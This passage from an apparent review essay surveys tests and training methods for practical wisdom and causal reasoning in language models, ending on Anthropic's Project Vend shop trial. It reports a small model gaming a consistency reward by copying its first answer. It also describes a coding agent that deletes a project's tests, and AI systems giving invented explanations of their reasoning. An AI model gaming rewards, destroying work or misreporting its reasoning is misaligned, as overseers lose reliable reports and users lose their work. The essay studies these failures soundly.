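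Gemini 3.1 Pro, which almost never repaired a failing system, is therefore among the best at answering a question about one. The GPT-6 models show the opposite pattern. They led on repairs, but on the harder questions GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the software that managed its work. With a range that wide, none of these percentages should be treated as a fixed property of a model. The results also mean that "causal reasoning" covers at least two abilities, answering a causal question and working out which one to ask, and a model can be better at one than the other. The clinic's doctors need both, because someone has to think of asking whether the sickest patients were the ones who got the drug before anyone can calculate the answer.

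The hardest choices in ACED-QUERY, for every version of the software, required the agent to improve one outcome without harming another. In one, the agent had to help a screening programme detect a disorder earlier without increasing the burden of false positives. The right choice was a larger panel of tests, which raised early detection from 64.5% to 88.6% and left false positives almost unchanged. An agent has to compare the options on both outcomes to find it, because one that looks only at detection may pick an option that frightens many healthy families. Across all the models, agents got only about half of the choices of this kind right.

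Even in this task, the designers specify which outcome the agent must protect and how much harm to it is acceptable, whereas the doctor with the eighty-six-year-old patient has to work out both herself.

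## Tests of wise judgement and of knowing one's limits

A doctor who knows what a drug does still has to judge whether an eighty-six-year-old patient should take it. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1970s and have several ways of measuring it in people. Language models often do well on the measures researchers have tried on them, but these mostly compare a model's answers with what people approve of. Knowing one's limits is easier to test in a model, because testers can compare its confidence with the facts.

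### How psychologists measure wisdom

Some psychologists test wisdom by asking people about themselves. *Beyond artificial intelligence* (Jeste, Graham and colleagues, 2020) describes questionnaires on qualities such as emotional control, compassion and self-reflection. The answers can mislead, because an unwise person may not know he is unwise.

In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, researchers score what people say about a problem. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, the paradigm treats wisdom as a kind of expertise in life's serious problems. In one dilemma, people look back on their lives and realise that they have not achieved what they once wanted to. The participant has to say what someone in that situation could consider and do.

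In the study described in *Wisdom and value orientations*, participants had ten minutes to think about this dilemma and then answered aloud. Ten trained students rated the transcripts, with two students assigned to each of five criteria. The remarks in the table are invented examples of what might earn a high rating.

| Criterion | A remark that might score well |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | "Many people feel this around retirement, when work stops filling the day." |
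| Procedural knowledge (how to deal with problems) | "He could talk to someone who gave up the same ambition." |
| Awareness of life stage and circumstances | "At thirty she could still retrain. At seventy she might teach." |
| Awareness that values differ | "Some people would mind this much less than others." |
| Recognising and managing uncertainty | "He can't know that he would have been happier, so he should try something small first." |

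A participant's score is the mean of the ten ratings. If the five pairs of raters gave 4 and 5, 5 and 5, 6 and 6, 5 and 6, and 6 and 6, the score would be 5.4.

The advice "It's never too late, so apply tomorrow" would score badly under the Berlin method, although it might be exactly what one particular person needs to hear. *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom* reports a similar objection from critics, who say the method's problems are vague and draw out general reflection instead of concrete advice. Participants in that paper's study were told to imagine that a camera was a friend or teacher and to advise that person directly.

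In 2020 Igor Grossmann and colleagues proposed a Common Wisdom Model, which combines moral grounding with metacognition. *Charting Pandemic Waters* (2020), an episode of the podcast On Wisdom, links the model to a task force of wisdom researchers that met in Toronto. The metacognitive part includes taking other people's perspectives and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The model includes moral grounding because someone could be very good at both and use them to swindle people.

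Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*, finds this a convincing model of wise reasoning but doubts that it covers wise behaviour. She says that after more than twenty years of studying wisdom, she can answer a difficult life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and endless meetings, she sometimes yells and slams doors, or wants to.

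Researchers do not seem to have published scores for language models on the Berlin dilemmas. A current model would probably do well, since it can easily mention uncertainty and differing values in every answer. Automatic scoring could make high scores even easier to get. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) presents a system that scores people's answers to dilemmas with word lists for each of five components, including perspective-taking and intellectual humility, and then combines the results using 21 rules. Someone who knew the lists could raise her score by including the right words, without improving her judgement.

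### Situational judgement tests

Employers often use situational judgement tests, which describe a difficult situation at work and offer several possible actions. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) compared five chatbots with 276 people applying to become pilots on one such test.

The test has twelve situations about teamwork, each with four possible actions. The person or chatbot picks the best and the worst action in each. Each correct pick earns a point, and picking the worst action as the best, or the best as the worst, loses a point, so scores run from −24 to +24. The correct answers come from the ratings of 109 experts. Each chatbot took the test ten times.

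The applicants scored 14.2 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4, Microsoft Copilot 17.5, you.com's assistant 16.8, ChatGPT 14.5 and Gemini 13.9. Pilot applicants tend to do better than the general public on such tests, so this was a demanding comparison. The answer key was unpublished, so the chatbots are unlikely to have memorised it.

The averages don't show some odd behaviour. Gemini and the you.com assistant sometimes chose the same action as the best in one run and the worst in another. In one situation, none of the five chatbots ever picked the experts' best action, although 59% of the applicants did.

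A test with more recent models gave less impressive results. In *Artificial Professionalism* (2026), Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues used the official practice paper for an exam that helps decide which British doctors get specialty training. In April 2026 they put each of its 22 questions once to the free versions of six chatbots, including GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The chatbots got between 59% and 71% of the marks, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

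The chatbots did much better when they had to choose three suitable actions from a list (80%) than when they had to rank four or five actions (57%). The scoring explains part of this gap. In the ranking questions, an action earns a mark only if it is in the right position. If the official order is A, B, C, D, E and a chatbot answers B, C, D, E, A, it gets no marks, although it has misplaced only one action relative to the others. The real exam gives partial credit for near misses. Random guessing would also earn about 21% of the marks on the ranking questions and up to 38% on the choice questions.

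The answer key has been online since 2023, so the chatbots may have seen it in training, yet they averaged only 66%. No doctors took the test for comparison, so it is unclear whether that is a bad result. Ahmed and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT scored 76% on a related exam for junior doctors but got full marks on only 9% of the questions. The two exams differ too much for the lower score to show that chatbots have got worse. But the results do not suggest that the success of 2024 carries over to every test of this kind.

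Models have also done well on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 could also write new questions for them. It may understand emotions well, or it may have learned what psychologists regard as a good answer, which would be enough for both tasks.

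### Moral advice and blind comparisons

Jeste and colleagues propose a test of artificial wisdom based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human evaluator holds typed conversations with a person and with a machine, asking both about moral dilemmas. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell them apart. Jeste and colleagues think that only humans can truly be wise, because wisdom needs consciousness and will, so a machine that passed would show only that it can act on wise principles.

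The test would be a poor measure even of that. The person in the other conversation may not be wise, so a machine could pass by giving equally foolish answers. A machine could also fail by being too patient or too well informed. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) dealt with part of this problem by having 299 American adults first rate the quality of moral evaluations written by humans and GPT-4, without knowing who had written them. The participants then tried to tell which were GPT-4's.

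Other researchers compare models with an expert. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the New York Times. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a 2023 pilot study in which participants with experience of ethical decisions compared the usefulness of his advice with GPT-4's on twenty dilemmas from the column. The researchers first showed GPT-4 one of his replies as an example, so that a difference in style would not decide the comparison.

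*The AI interviewer*, summarising this kind of research, reports that people sometimes rate models' moral explanations at least as highly as other people's, and that models have rivalled expert ethicists in perceived expertise. It adds that researchers still disagree about whether such tests measure what they are supposed to.

"Perceived" matters here because people who rate advice about whether to report a brother's tax fraud can see whether it is clear, kind and balanced, but not what would happen to the brother. Nor can they see whether the adviser has missed something that only a person who knew the family would think of. Matching the style removes one advantage of fluent prose, but a model can still win by being thorough and tactful. These are real virtues in an adviser, but they are easier to recognise in a paragraph than good judgement is.

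### Calibration and abstention

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 80% of the statements they make with 80% confidence would be true. Testers can check this without agreeing on what wisdom is, as long as the questions have known answers.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence gives no clue to which answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says it is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60 right. Another model also gets 60 right, but it is 90% sure of 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 15% sure of the other 40, of which 6 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful, because a doctor using it would know which answers to check.

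A model that knows its limits should also abstain when it is too unsure. The threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", guessing can only raise the score. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In real life, someone has to decide how bad a mistake would be. The chance of being wrong is a matter of fact, but the decision to abstain also depends on what is at stake and for whom.

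Overconfidence means being more sure than one's results justify. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, test for it by comparing models' ratings of their own confidence with their performance. Their benchmark includes many other tests, such as economic games and questionnaires on self-reflection. They conclude that language models, especially the larger ones, are highly rational overall. This does not show that the models know their limits, because a model can raise its overall score by cooperating in a game or describing itself as reflective. If the overconfidence test compares only average confidence with average performance, it also cannot distinguish the two models in the example above.

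Describing oneself as humble is a particularly weak sign of knowing one's limits. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026), language models and human experts assessed cases of neurodevelopmental disorders and completed a questionnaire on intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0. But within each group, respondents who rated themselves humbler made decisions no more consistent with their own assessments of how well the person functioned. The result for the experts is stronger evidence because their scores varied a good deal, whereas the models' scores were so similar that a link would have been difficult to detect.

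### A graduate economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether models notice when something has misled them. He gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer. The problems are not public, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each problem also had a second version, with an added passage that looked useful but did not change the answer. For instance, a problem about how many hours someone will choose to work might also mention what her neighbour earns.

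Without the irrelevant passage, the models got 59% of the problems right on average, and the best model got 83%. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking for a full explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but the passage still lowered it by about as much as before. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others.

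In separate conversations, Akimitsu had the models rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the problems into four groups by the model's own rating of the original version and gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model's rating of the problem | Without the irrelevant passage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67 | 49 |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68 | 53 |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59 | 49 |
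| 7.6–9.5 | 38 | 32 |

The models could recognise the hardest problems, but their difficulty ratings were otherwise of little use. They did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next-easiest group. The irrelevant passage also hurt their performance most on the problems they rated easiest, which a human supervisor would be least likely to check.

Part of that pattern arises because the passage cannot worsen results that are already always wrong. In the hardest group, 42% of model-problem pairs never produced a right answer even without the passage. When Akimitsu excluded every pair that succeeded less than half the time, the relation between rated difficulty and damage was half as strong.

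The models also rated problems containing the irrelevant passage as slightly easier, by 0.18 points out of 10. This is weak support for the title's "more confident", because a difference that large could fairly easily arise by chance (p = 0.071). Difficulty is also different from confidence, since a student can call a problem easy and still doubt her answer. The safer conclusion is that the models did not rate the misleading versions as harder, although they got more of them wrong.

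When Akimitsu asked the models for a written explanation, they supplied one 92% of the time with the irrelevant passage and 93% without it. The final answer followed from the reasoning 85% of the time with the passage and 86% without it. A reader who checked only whether the explanation was coherent would have missed most of the additional mistakes.

No people took the exam. Economics students can be misled too, and it would be useful to know whether they realise it more often than machines do. The ability matters outside exams because practical problems include many irrelevant details. A patient may mention her diet, her late husband's illness and a pain in her foot, and a good doctor has to work out which of these matter to the decision about the drug.

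### Nusbaum's objection

Tests of wisdom, unlike economics exams, have no answer key, so a fluent mistake can go unpenalised. Howard Nusbaum, a psychologist at the University of Chicago's Center for Practical Wisdom, raises a related objection in *How to make Artificial Wisdom possible* (2020). He argues that existing tests examine the result a computer reaches and not how it got there.

Suppose two advisers tell the eighty-six-year-old woman to refuse the drug. One has worked out that she values a clear mind more than a few extra months. The other has noticed that people in stories about very old patients usually refuse treatment. A rater would give both the same mark. But only the first adviser is likely to help the next patient, who is also eighty-six but wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter's wedding.

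The natural reply is that people judge human wisdom by its outputs too. The Berlin raters, for example, read only transcripts. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson and colleagues say that a benchmark for wisdom must evaluate the reasoning as well as the outcome. But they also write that the wisdom of AI systems, as with people, "will be judged by the rest of us". They recommend introducing such systems slowly because testers can judge so little in advance.

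The reply works against anyone who thinks that outputs can never be evidence of wisdom, though it is a weaker defence of the present tests. Mittelstädt and colleagues note that situational judgement scores predict how well people do their jobs, but say it is unclear whether a chatbot with a high score will behave well elsewhere. A person who gives good answers about teamwork has usually worked in teams, while a chatbot may have reached the same answers in some other way. Researchers would therefore have to establish the link between scores and behaviour again for chatbots.

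Testers can also learn about a model's process by collecting more outputs. Asking the same question ten times showed that two of the chatbots in the 2024 study could rank the same action best in one answer and worst in another. Adding an irrelevant passage showed that models were using information they should have ignored. The same method would work for advice. Something is wrong with the process if a model changes its recommendation when the patient is called Margaret instead of Joan, or keeps it the same when she mentions the wedding.

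This does not fully answer Nusbaum, since any finite set of variations will miss some faults. Reading a model's written reasoning may help, but a model could, as people do, write a sensible justification for an answer it reached another way.

### What these tests measure about cause and effect

Situational judgement tests come closest to the causal reading of wisdom. Mittelstädt and colleagues say that doing well on them requires careful thought about the consequences of each action. But nobody carries out the actions. A model gets the point if it agrees with the experts, whether or not confronting a lazy colleague, for example, would have improved his work. ACED, by contrast, scores a repair by its effect on the system.

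The other tests involve even less causal knowledge. In the trolley problem, one of the dilemmas that Jeste and colleagues suggest, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The problem states the consequences, so the test-taker only has to choose between them. The Berlin raters can give credit for knowing how lives tend to go, but they do not check any predictions. Zhou and colleagues include some questions on causal reasoning in a much broader benchmark. In Akimitsu's exam, an AI model often has to work out what a person or firm will do in given conditions, but the problem supplies the economic model, so the AI can answer correctly without knowing how real people behave.

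A model could therefore do well on most of these measures and still be bad at foreseeing the effects of its advice. A better test would randomly assign people with a conflict at work to get advice from a language model or an experienced mentor, then compare their outcomes a year later. Researchers would first have to decide whether to count promotions, friendships or peace of mind, and which adviser did better might depend on that choice.

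## Attempts to build practical wisdom

If machines lack practical wisdom, developers might be able to train it into them or add it from outside. Researchers have proposed at least five ways to do this. Training on causal problems is the only one whose proponents report experiments. The others are designs, though some use methods that engineers already apply to other tasks.

| Route | What developers train or add | What should come out | Evidence in the proposals |
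|---|---|---|---|
| Causal training | Practice on causal problems with checkable answers | A model that can trace the effects of a change | Experiments |
| Experience | Practice in realistic situations, and examples of good conduct | Good habits and an eye for particulars | Design only |
| Metacognition | Practice in choosing how to think | A model that knows which strategy to trust | Design only |
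| Governing layer | A separate check on goals | A system that changes or refuses bad goals | Design only |
| People and machines together | Better tools, and training for the people who use them | Better joint decisions | Design only |

### Practice in artificial worlds

Developers need correct answers to train a model to predict the effects of actions. Experiments that supply them are expensive, and no experiment can settle every counterfactual. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) avoids both problems by having language models write small artificial worlds as computer programs. Each program contains every mechanism in its world, so running it gives the answer to any causal question about that world.

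A language model starts with a program that has one variable. It then plans another variable, including its causes and effects, and writes the code. An ordinary program checks that the result runs and contains no circular causes, and the cycle repeats until the world is large enough. This is more reliable than writing everything at once. When GPT-5 wrote connected worlds of 20 variables in one go, only 50 out of 100 were right.

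Most of the training worlds use nonsense names, as some CLadder questions do. In one, a variable called MEVU depends on another variable, BELU, and on a hidden switch. With the switch at "m", MEVU is T if BELU is true and F if BELU is false. With the switch at "n", MEVU is Y or N instead. If the model is told that MEVU came out as F and asked what it would have been had BELU been true, it has to infer from F that the switch was at "m" and BELU was false. It then changes BELU to true, leaves the switch at "m", and gets T.

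The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answer questions about the worlds. The programs checked its answers, and the researchers trained the model further on only the correct solutions. They started with worlds of two variables and moved on to four, six and eight. This order worked better than using only the largest worlds, perhaps because a weak model solves too few hard problems to learn much.

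The table gives the percentage of questions the model got right on the first attempt. The model had trained only on nonsense worlds written as code, and all the test questions were new to it.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense worlds, as code | 14.7 | 39.2 |
| Medical worlds, as code | 18.3 | 31.1 |
| Medical worlds, in words | 12.3 | 30.9 |
| School arithmetic as code, counterfactuals | 23.1 | 36.4 |
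| School arithmetic as code, interventions | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| School arithmetic in words, with some facts missing | 13.8 | 19.4 |
| Three standard probability networks, average | 3.8 | 10.8 |

The training transfers to other subjects and to ordinary language. It improved the model's score on medical worlds described in words more than training on nonsense worlds described in words did, which raised the score to only about 19%. But the gains were smaller on problems that other people constructed, and on the arithmetic problems the model hardly improved at predicting the effects of an intervention, the ability that matters most for the causal reading. The much larger GPT-5.5, without this training, scored 44.7% on the nonsense worlds and 60.9% on the medical ones. The small model nearly matched it on the kind of problem it had practised but was still far behind on medicine.

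Another result suggests that the training added less than the table implies. On the arithmetic problems and the probability networks, Astorga and colleagues also let the models try each question several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, the trained model led the untrained one by less than three percentage points on every test. On one network, it solved 23.5% of the questions and the untrained model solved 22%. On unfamiliar problems, the training therefore seems mostly to have made the model more likely to find on its first try answers it could already find occasionally, rather than to have given it a new ability. That is still useful, since a patient needs good advice the first time.

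The worlds also leave out the hardest part of the clinic's problem, which is finding out which mechanisms are at work. Every question comes with a full description of the mechanisms, so the model only has to trace a change through them. The doctors in the two clinics with identical records had no such description, and they could not have worked one out from practice in these worlds.

When the known facts allow several outcomes for a counterfactual, the checking program accepts any of them. For the patient who died after taking the clinic's drug, either "she would have lived without it" or "she would have died anyway" could earn full marks. A wise doctor would say that the facts are not enough to tell, but this training does nothing to teach the model to say so.

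Developers could produce a lot of such training material cheaply. A slightly larger Qwen model improved about as much from worlds it had written itself as from worlds written by GPT-5. Astorga and colleagues also turned an existing medical document, the NIH Stroke Scale, into a program and used it to generate thousands of extra questions, which improved the model's answers about the scale. But doctors use the scale to rate signs of a stroke and add up the points. Changing a rating changes the total but nothing in the patient's brain, so a model could master every "intervention" on the scale without learning anything about how to treat a stroke.

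### Changing a condition and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, try to improve causal reasoning without any correct answers to train on. In their method, double counterfactual consistency, the model answers a question, changes a condition in it and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. The last question should be the same as the first, so the first and last answers should match.

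For example, a baker who sells 12 loaves at £3 each takes £36. If he had sold 10, he would have taken £30. If the number is then changed back to 12, the answer should be £36 again, and a model that still answers £30 has failed to reverse the change.

Developers can use the method as a filter, having the model try again until its first and last answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. They can also reward agreement during training. Lin and colleagues tested both uses with six open models on school mathematics problems to which someone had added either an irrelevant detail or a new condition that changed the reasoning. In most cases, both raised accuracy substantially compared with asking the question directly and with showing the model two worked examples first. Training did slightly better than the filter.

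The benefits did not extend far. On programming problems that contained a counterfactual, the Llama models improved but the others got worse. On the school problems without the additions, the method did little or no better than the worked examples. Lin and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised many of these problems and so had little to gain from reasoning about them.

The method also has a loophole, because it never checks the middle answer. A model that ignored the change and answered £36 three times would pass. Since the model writes all three answers in one response, it can copy the first. Lin and colleagues found a small Llama model taking this kind of shortcut after they trained it for longer than usual. They recommend stopping the training early or asking the model the three questions separately, which takes more computation.

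Even a genuine match between the two answers shows only that the model is consistent. If the model wrongly treats the clinic's drug as harmful, it can make the same mistake in both answers. Reversing a condition in a question also differs from reversing an action, because a doctor who gives a drug and then withdraws it does not return the patient to her earlier state. The method gives a model practice in tracking an imagined change, which foresight requires, but it does not teach the model which changes in the world last.

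### Learning from experience and from good examples

Aristotle held that practical wisdom takes years of experience. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) conclude from this that nobody can program it into a machine in advance. They argue that developers should instead build a system that can form habits, then put it in an environment where it can acquire good ones. They consider reinforcement learning the natural method.

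They suggest three sources of reward for such a system to learn from. The first is other people's negative reactions to bad behaviour, which the system could treat as a penalty. The second is its own review of what it did, in which it could judge whether something else would have been better. The third is observation of people of excellent character. For this they propose inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone act, works out which goals would best explain the behaviour, and then learns to pursue those goals itself. A system that watched a good doctor treat many elderly patients might infer that she considers their mental clarity as well as their survival, although nobody had written this down.

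The system would need many recorded examples. Berberich and Diepold consider old accounts of admirable people, such as Plutarch's biographies, but think there are too few and their situations differ too much from modern ones. They would rather record large numbers of people responding to a set of standard situations. Not all of these people would be admirable, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

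Their proposal covers noticing what matters in a situation, a part of practical wisdom that most tests leave out. When an elderly woman gets on a full bus, for example, the difficulty lies in noticing her, and deciding to offer her a seat is then easy. A written dilemma removes this difficulty by stating that there is a problem and listing the facts that matter. A machine that learned from ordinary situations would have to pick out the important facts for itself.

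But the experience that would teach a machine most is expensive or dangerous to provide, as Berberich and Diepold recognise. High-stakes situations are rare, so a machine that had to wait for them would learn very slowly. Staging them could hurt people, and removing the danger would make them less realistic. Reinforcement learning also requires a system to try actions whose results it doesn't know. Surgeons usually learn under a supervisor who can step in, and even so their early patients bear some of the risk. Berberich and Diepold think the best option may be realistic simulations combined with limits on what the machine may try in the real world. They also warn that what a machine learns in one environment may fail in another.

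Berberich and Diepold describe specifying the reward as the major challenge. If a machine infers its goals from how good people behave, nobody has to write the goals down, but many goals can explain the same behaviour. A doctor who withholds the drug may want to keep her patient's mind clear or to save the hospital money. Someone must also decide whom the machine should imitate. They suggest that each culture could choose its own role models, perhaps by a democratic vote. This would settle the choice in practice, but it would not show that the people chosen were wise.

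Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, advocates building AI around a learned world model, which predicts how the world will change. A system with such a model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, and so avoid some dangerous experience. This route is the closest of all to the causal reading, because its central component predicts what the system's own actions will bring about.

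But world models also have difficulty with rare events, because they learn from data and are likely to be least accurate about events that seldom appear in it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about general agents has the same gap. If a disaster is impossible in the model, practising inside the model will not prepare the system for it. Even a perfect model would not determine which ends the system should pursue.

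### Choosing between strategies

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson and colleagues divide wise thinking into two levels of strategy. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself and include rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case", and narratives, in which a person uses causal knowledge and similar past cases to picture how things might turn out. Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones.

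They give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. "Trust your own judgement" and "trust people who know more" are both sensible rules, but they conflict here, so Daphne needs some way of choosing between them. On this account, metacognition also has to find the information that a strategy requires and check the result, so that a rule which usually works doesn't lead to something absurd.

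Knowledge of cause and effect belongs mostly to the lower level. A machine could therefore predict consequences well and still be unwise, for example by relying on its predictions as much in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones. More causal training might not correct this, because the fault is in how the machine uses its knowledge.

Johnson and colleagues propose two ways to train the higher level. Developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for a certain strategy, such as admitting ignorance, and then train it to carry out that strategy well. Alternatively, they could check whether the model can plausibly explain its choice of strategy, and then train the choice and the final answer together.

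The paper also proposes changes to how a system works. The system could pause when its confidence falls below a threshold, then try again or look for outside confirmation. It could rate the reliability of each of its sources and lower the rating when a source's information keeps leading to errors. A second model could audit the first one's reasoning, or several models could debate an answer before anyone sees it. Some of these ideas have precedents in existing systems, but the paper reports no trials of them.

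The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed training signal. Nusbaum's objection to tests of wisdom also applies to training, since developers usually score a model's output and not the strategy behind it. Johnson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's choices with those of a wise person, or judging whether its explanations are acceptable. The comparison requires developers to agree on who is wise. Judging explanations rewards a model for sounding reasonable. In Akimitsu's economics exam, the models' explanations stayed about as coherent when an irrelevant passage led them to wrong answers. Johnson and colleagues also note that AI systems can invent false explanations of what they did, and that people may do the same.

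The obstacle is smaller for some parts of metacognition than for others. Where questions have known answers, developers can reward a model for abstaining when it should. Daphne's decision to defer to her colleague is harder to score, because the patient might have recovered either way. Over thousands of similar cases, though, a hospital could find out whether doctors who defer get better results. So developers could probably train a good deal of metacognition where decisions repeat and the results are clear. They would have much less evidence to use for a decision that someone makes once in a lifetime.

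Johnson and colleagues hope that this approach would also reduce the need to agree on values. Developers would give machines good strategies for handling conflicts between values, rather than the right values. One candidate is a bias towards inaction, which means that a machine does not act if the action risks harm according to any of several conflicting norms. Johnson and colleagues add that the machine would need metacognition to apply this sensibly. For the eighty-six-year-old patient, either choice risks harm. The rule favours withholding the drug only if letting someone die counts as inaction, and people disagree about whether it does.

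### A layer that questions the goal

Chang argues that builders have to install wisdom separately from intelligence, and proposes a layer above the part of a system that pursues goals. Before the system acts, this layer must explicitly specify how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses would be irreversible.

The layer has four parts, which he illustrates with a coding agent that tidies a project by deleting its tests. The first part rewrites the goal, so "clean up the files" might become "clean up the files so that the project still works next year, other programmers can still repair it, and nothing important disappears for good". The second part checks whether the action is permissible under legitimate authority. It can allow harm, as when a surgeon harms a patient's body with her consent to cure her. If the first two parts disagree, or the evidence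 is too thin, the third part can choose a reversible step, pass the decision to a person, or refuse. Here it might move the tests to an archive and ask the programmer before deleting anything.

The fourth part lets people revise the layer's rules but protects some from revision. Chang compares this with Odysseus, who had himself bound before his ship reached the Sirens because he knew their song would make him want to steer towards them. A company might similarly decide, while nobody is in a hurry, that no manager facing a deadline may switch off the check on irreversible actions.

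The layer also keeps six separate ratings of a proposed action, including its time horizon, the people it affects and the permanence of any loss. Chang does not combine them into one score at the start, because a high rating could then hide a low one. For example, a plan that promised large benefits over fifty years might pass even if it ruined the people living next to the site.

Chang supports the design with eight cases, including social media and the surgeon. He writes that without test results the architecture's effectiveness is "a claim, not a demonstration", and he leaves the experimental tests and the formulas for the ratings to later work.

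Even a layer that worked as intended would need someone to set its standards. Chang proposes that legitimate governance should do this, though he admits it can be hard to identify. He would look for proper authorisation, real accountability and no sign that wrongdoers have taken control. In one of his cases, an employee discovers that her institution is defrauding the public, but its rules forbid her to tell anyone. A layer that followed the rules would help conceal the fraud, while one that applied Chang's test would have to decide whether the institution's leaders still had legitimate authority. That is at least as difficult as most of the decisions the layer was meant to supervise. If it decided wrongly, it might leak confidential documents from an honest firm.

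The owner of a system could also satisfy the requirements on paper. A lender could record that its system counts consequences for one year and considers only customers and shareholders, and give a reason for each choice. A regulator could then at least see what the lender chose to leave out, but the layer would enforce the lender's idea of what matters.

The layer also depends on causal knowledge. To recognise that deleting the tests is irreversible, it needs information about whether another copy exists and what the programmers use the tests for. If it relied on the same language model as the coding agent, it might miss the same consequences. Chang's design can therefore supplement causal training but not replace it.

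A modest version of practical wisdom would still be useful. People who disagree about the purpose of life can agree that an agent should ask before it permanently deletes someone's work. To follow this rule, the system must recognise a small class of dangerous actions, while the person it asks judges which goals are worth pursuing.

### Wisdom in people and machines together

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing her bicycle across the road. The car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian. An Uber employee in the driver's seat could have taken control, but the car had been driving well and she had mostly been looking at her phone. Karlan and Allen (2022) begin *Engineered wisdom for learning machines* with this crash. In their view, most decisions that involve AI still depend on both a machine and a person, so they ask how the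 two can decide well together.

They describe practical wisdom as a collection of knowledge, understanding and skill that helps someone make better decisions in some area. Its two main components are breadth of understanding and metacognitive awareness. Breadth of understanding means knowing enough about enough different things to judge well. A history quiz champion who knows every date in a war may lack this understanding and have nothing useful to say about wars. Metacognitive awareness means knowing one's own limits and those of one's surroundings, and having a sensible plan for dealing with both.

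In the Tempe crash, breadth would have included knowing that such software can fail when it meets something unlike its training examples. Metacognitive awareness would have included knowing that a supervisor's attention drifts during a long stretch of good driving. Karlan and Allen mean these components for people, and the machine need not have either. They propose that engineers put as much wise design into the machines as they can and build realistic practice environments for the people who work with them. Behavioural scientists would design the exercises and measure whether the skills carry over to real use. The proposal is conceptual, and its success depends on whether they do. A supervisor who does well in a simulator, where she expects something to go wrong, may still stop watching on an uneventful night.

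Karlan and Allen treat wisdom as nothing more than its measurable components. They do so partly to answer the philosopher Jason Swartwood, who objects that researchers cannot measure the parts of practical wisdom without first knowing what success at the whole would be. Their view lets researchers start work without agreeing on a definition, but it doesn't specify what ends a wise person must have, so a swindler could have both components. Karlan and Allen want people to learn about the ethical side of their decisions, but they take no position on how much morality practical wisdom must contain.

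Sharing the work is attractive in the clinic because nobody would have to settle which values to give the machine. The machine could estimate what the drug would do and how uncertain that estimate was, and the patient could decide with her doctor whether the result was worth having.

But the arrangement works only if people have the time and attention to do their part. The employee in Tempe had the authority to intervene and tried to swerve, but too late. The doctor and her patient can take an afternoon to talk, but a programmer whose agent takes hundreds of small actions an hour cannot consider each one. If she checks only those the agent marks as important, she is relying on the agent's judgement of what matters.

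## What agents in real use show about foresight and judgement

Most designs for wiser machines have not been built, but companies have already given ordinary language models money to spend, staff to manage and research to do. These agents' mistakes are often easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether an agent failed to foresee a result or foresaw it and gave it too little weight.

### A shop in an office

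Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in spring 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a language model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the staff called the agent Claudius. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on the office messaging system. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and ask people at Andon Labs to do physical work for an hourly fee. Its instructions were to make a profit and not go bankrupt.

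The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them for less than it had paid, having quoted prices without checking the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could get one for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

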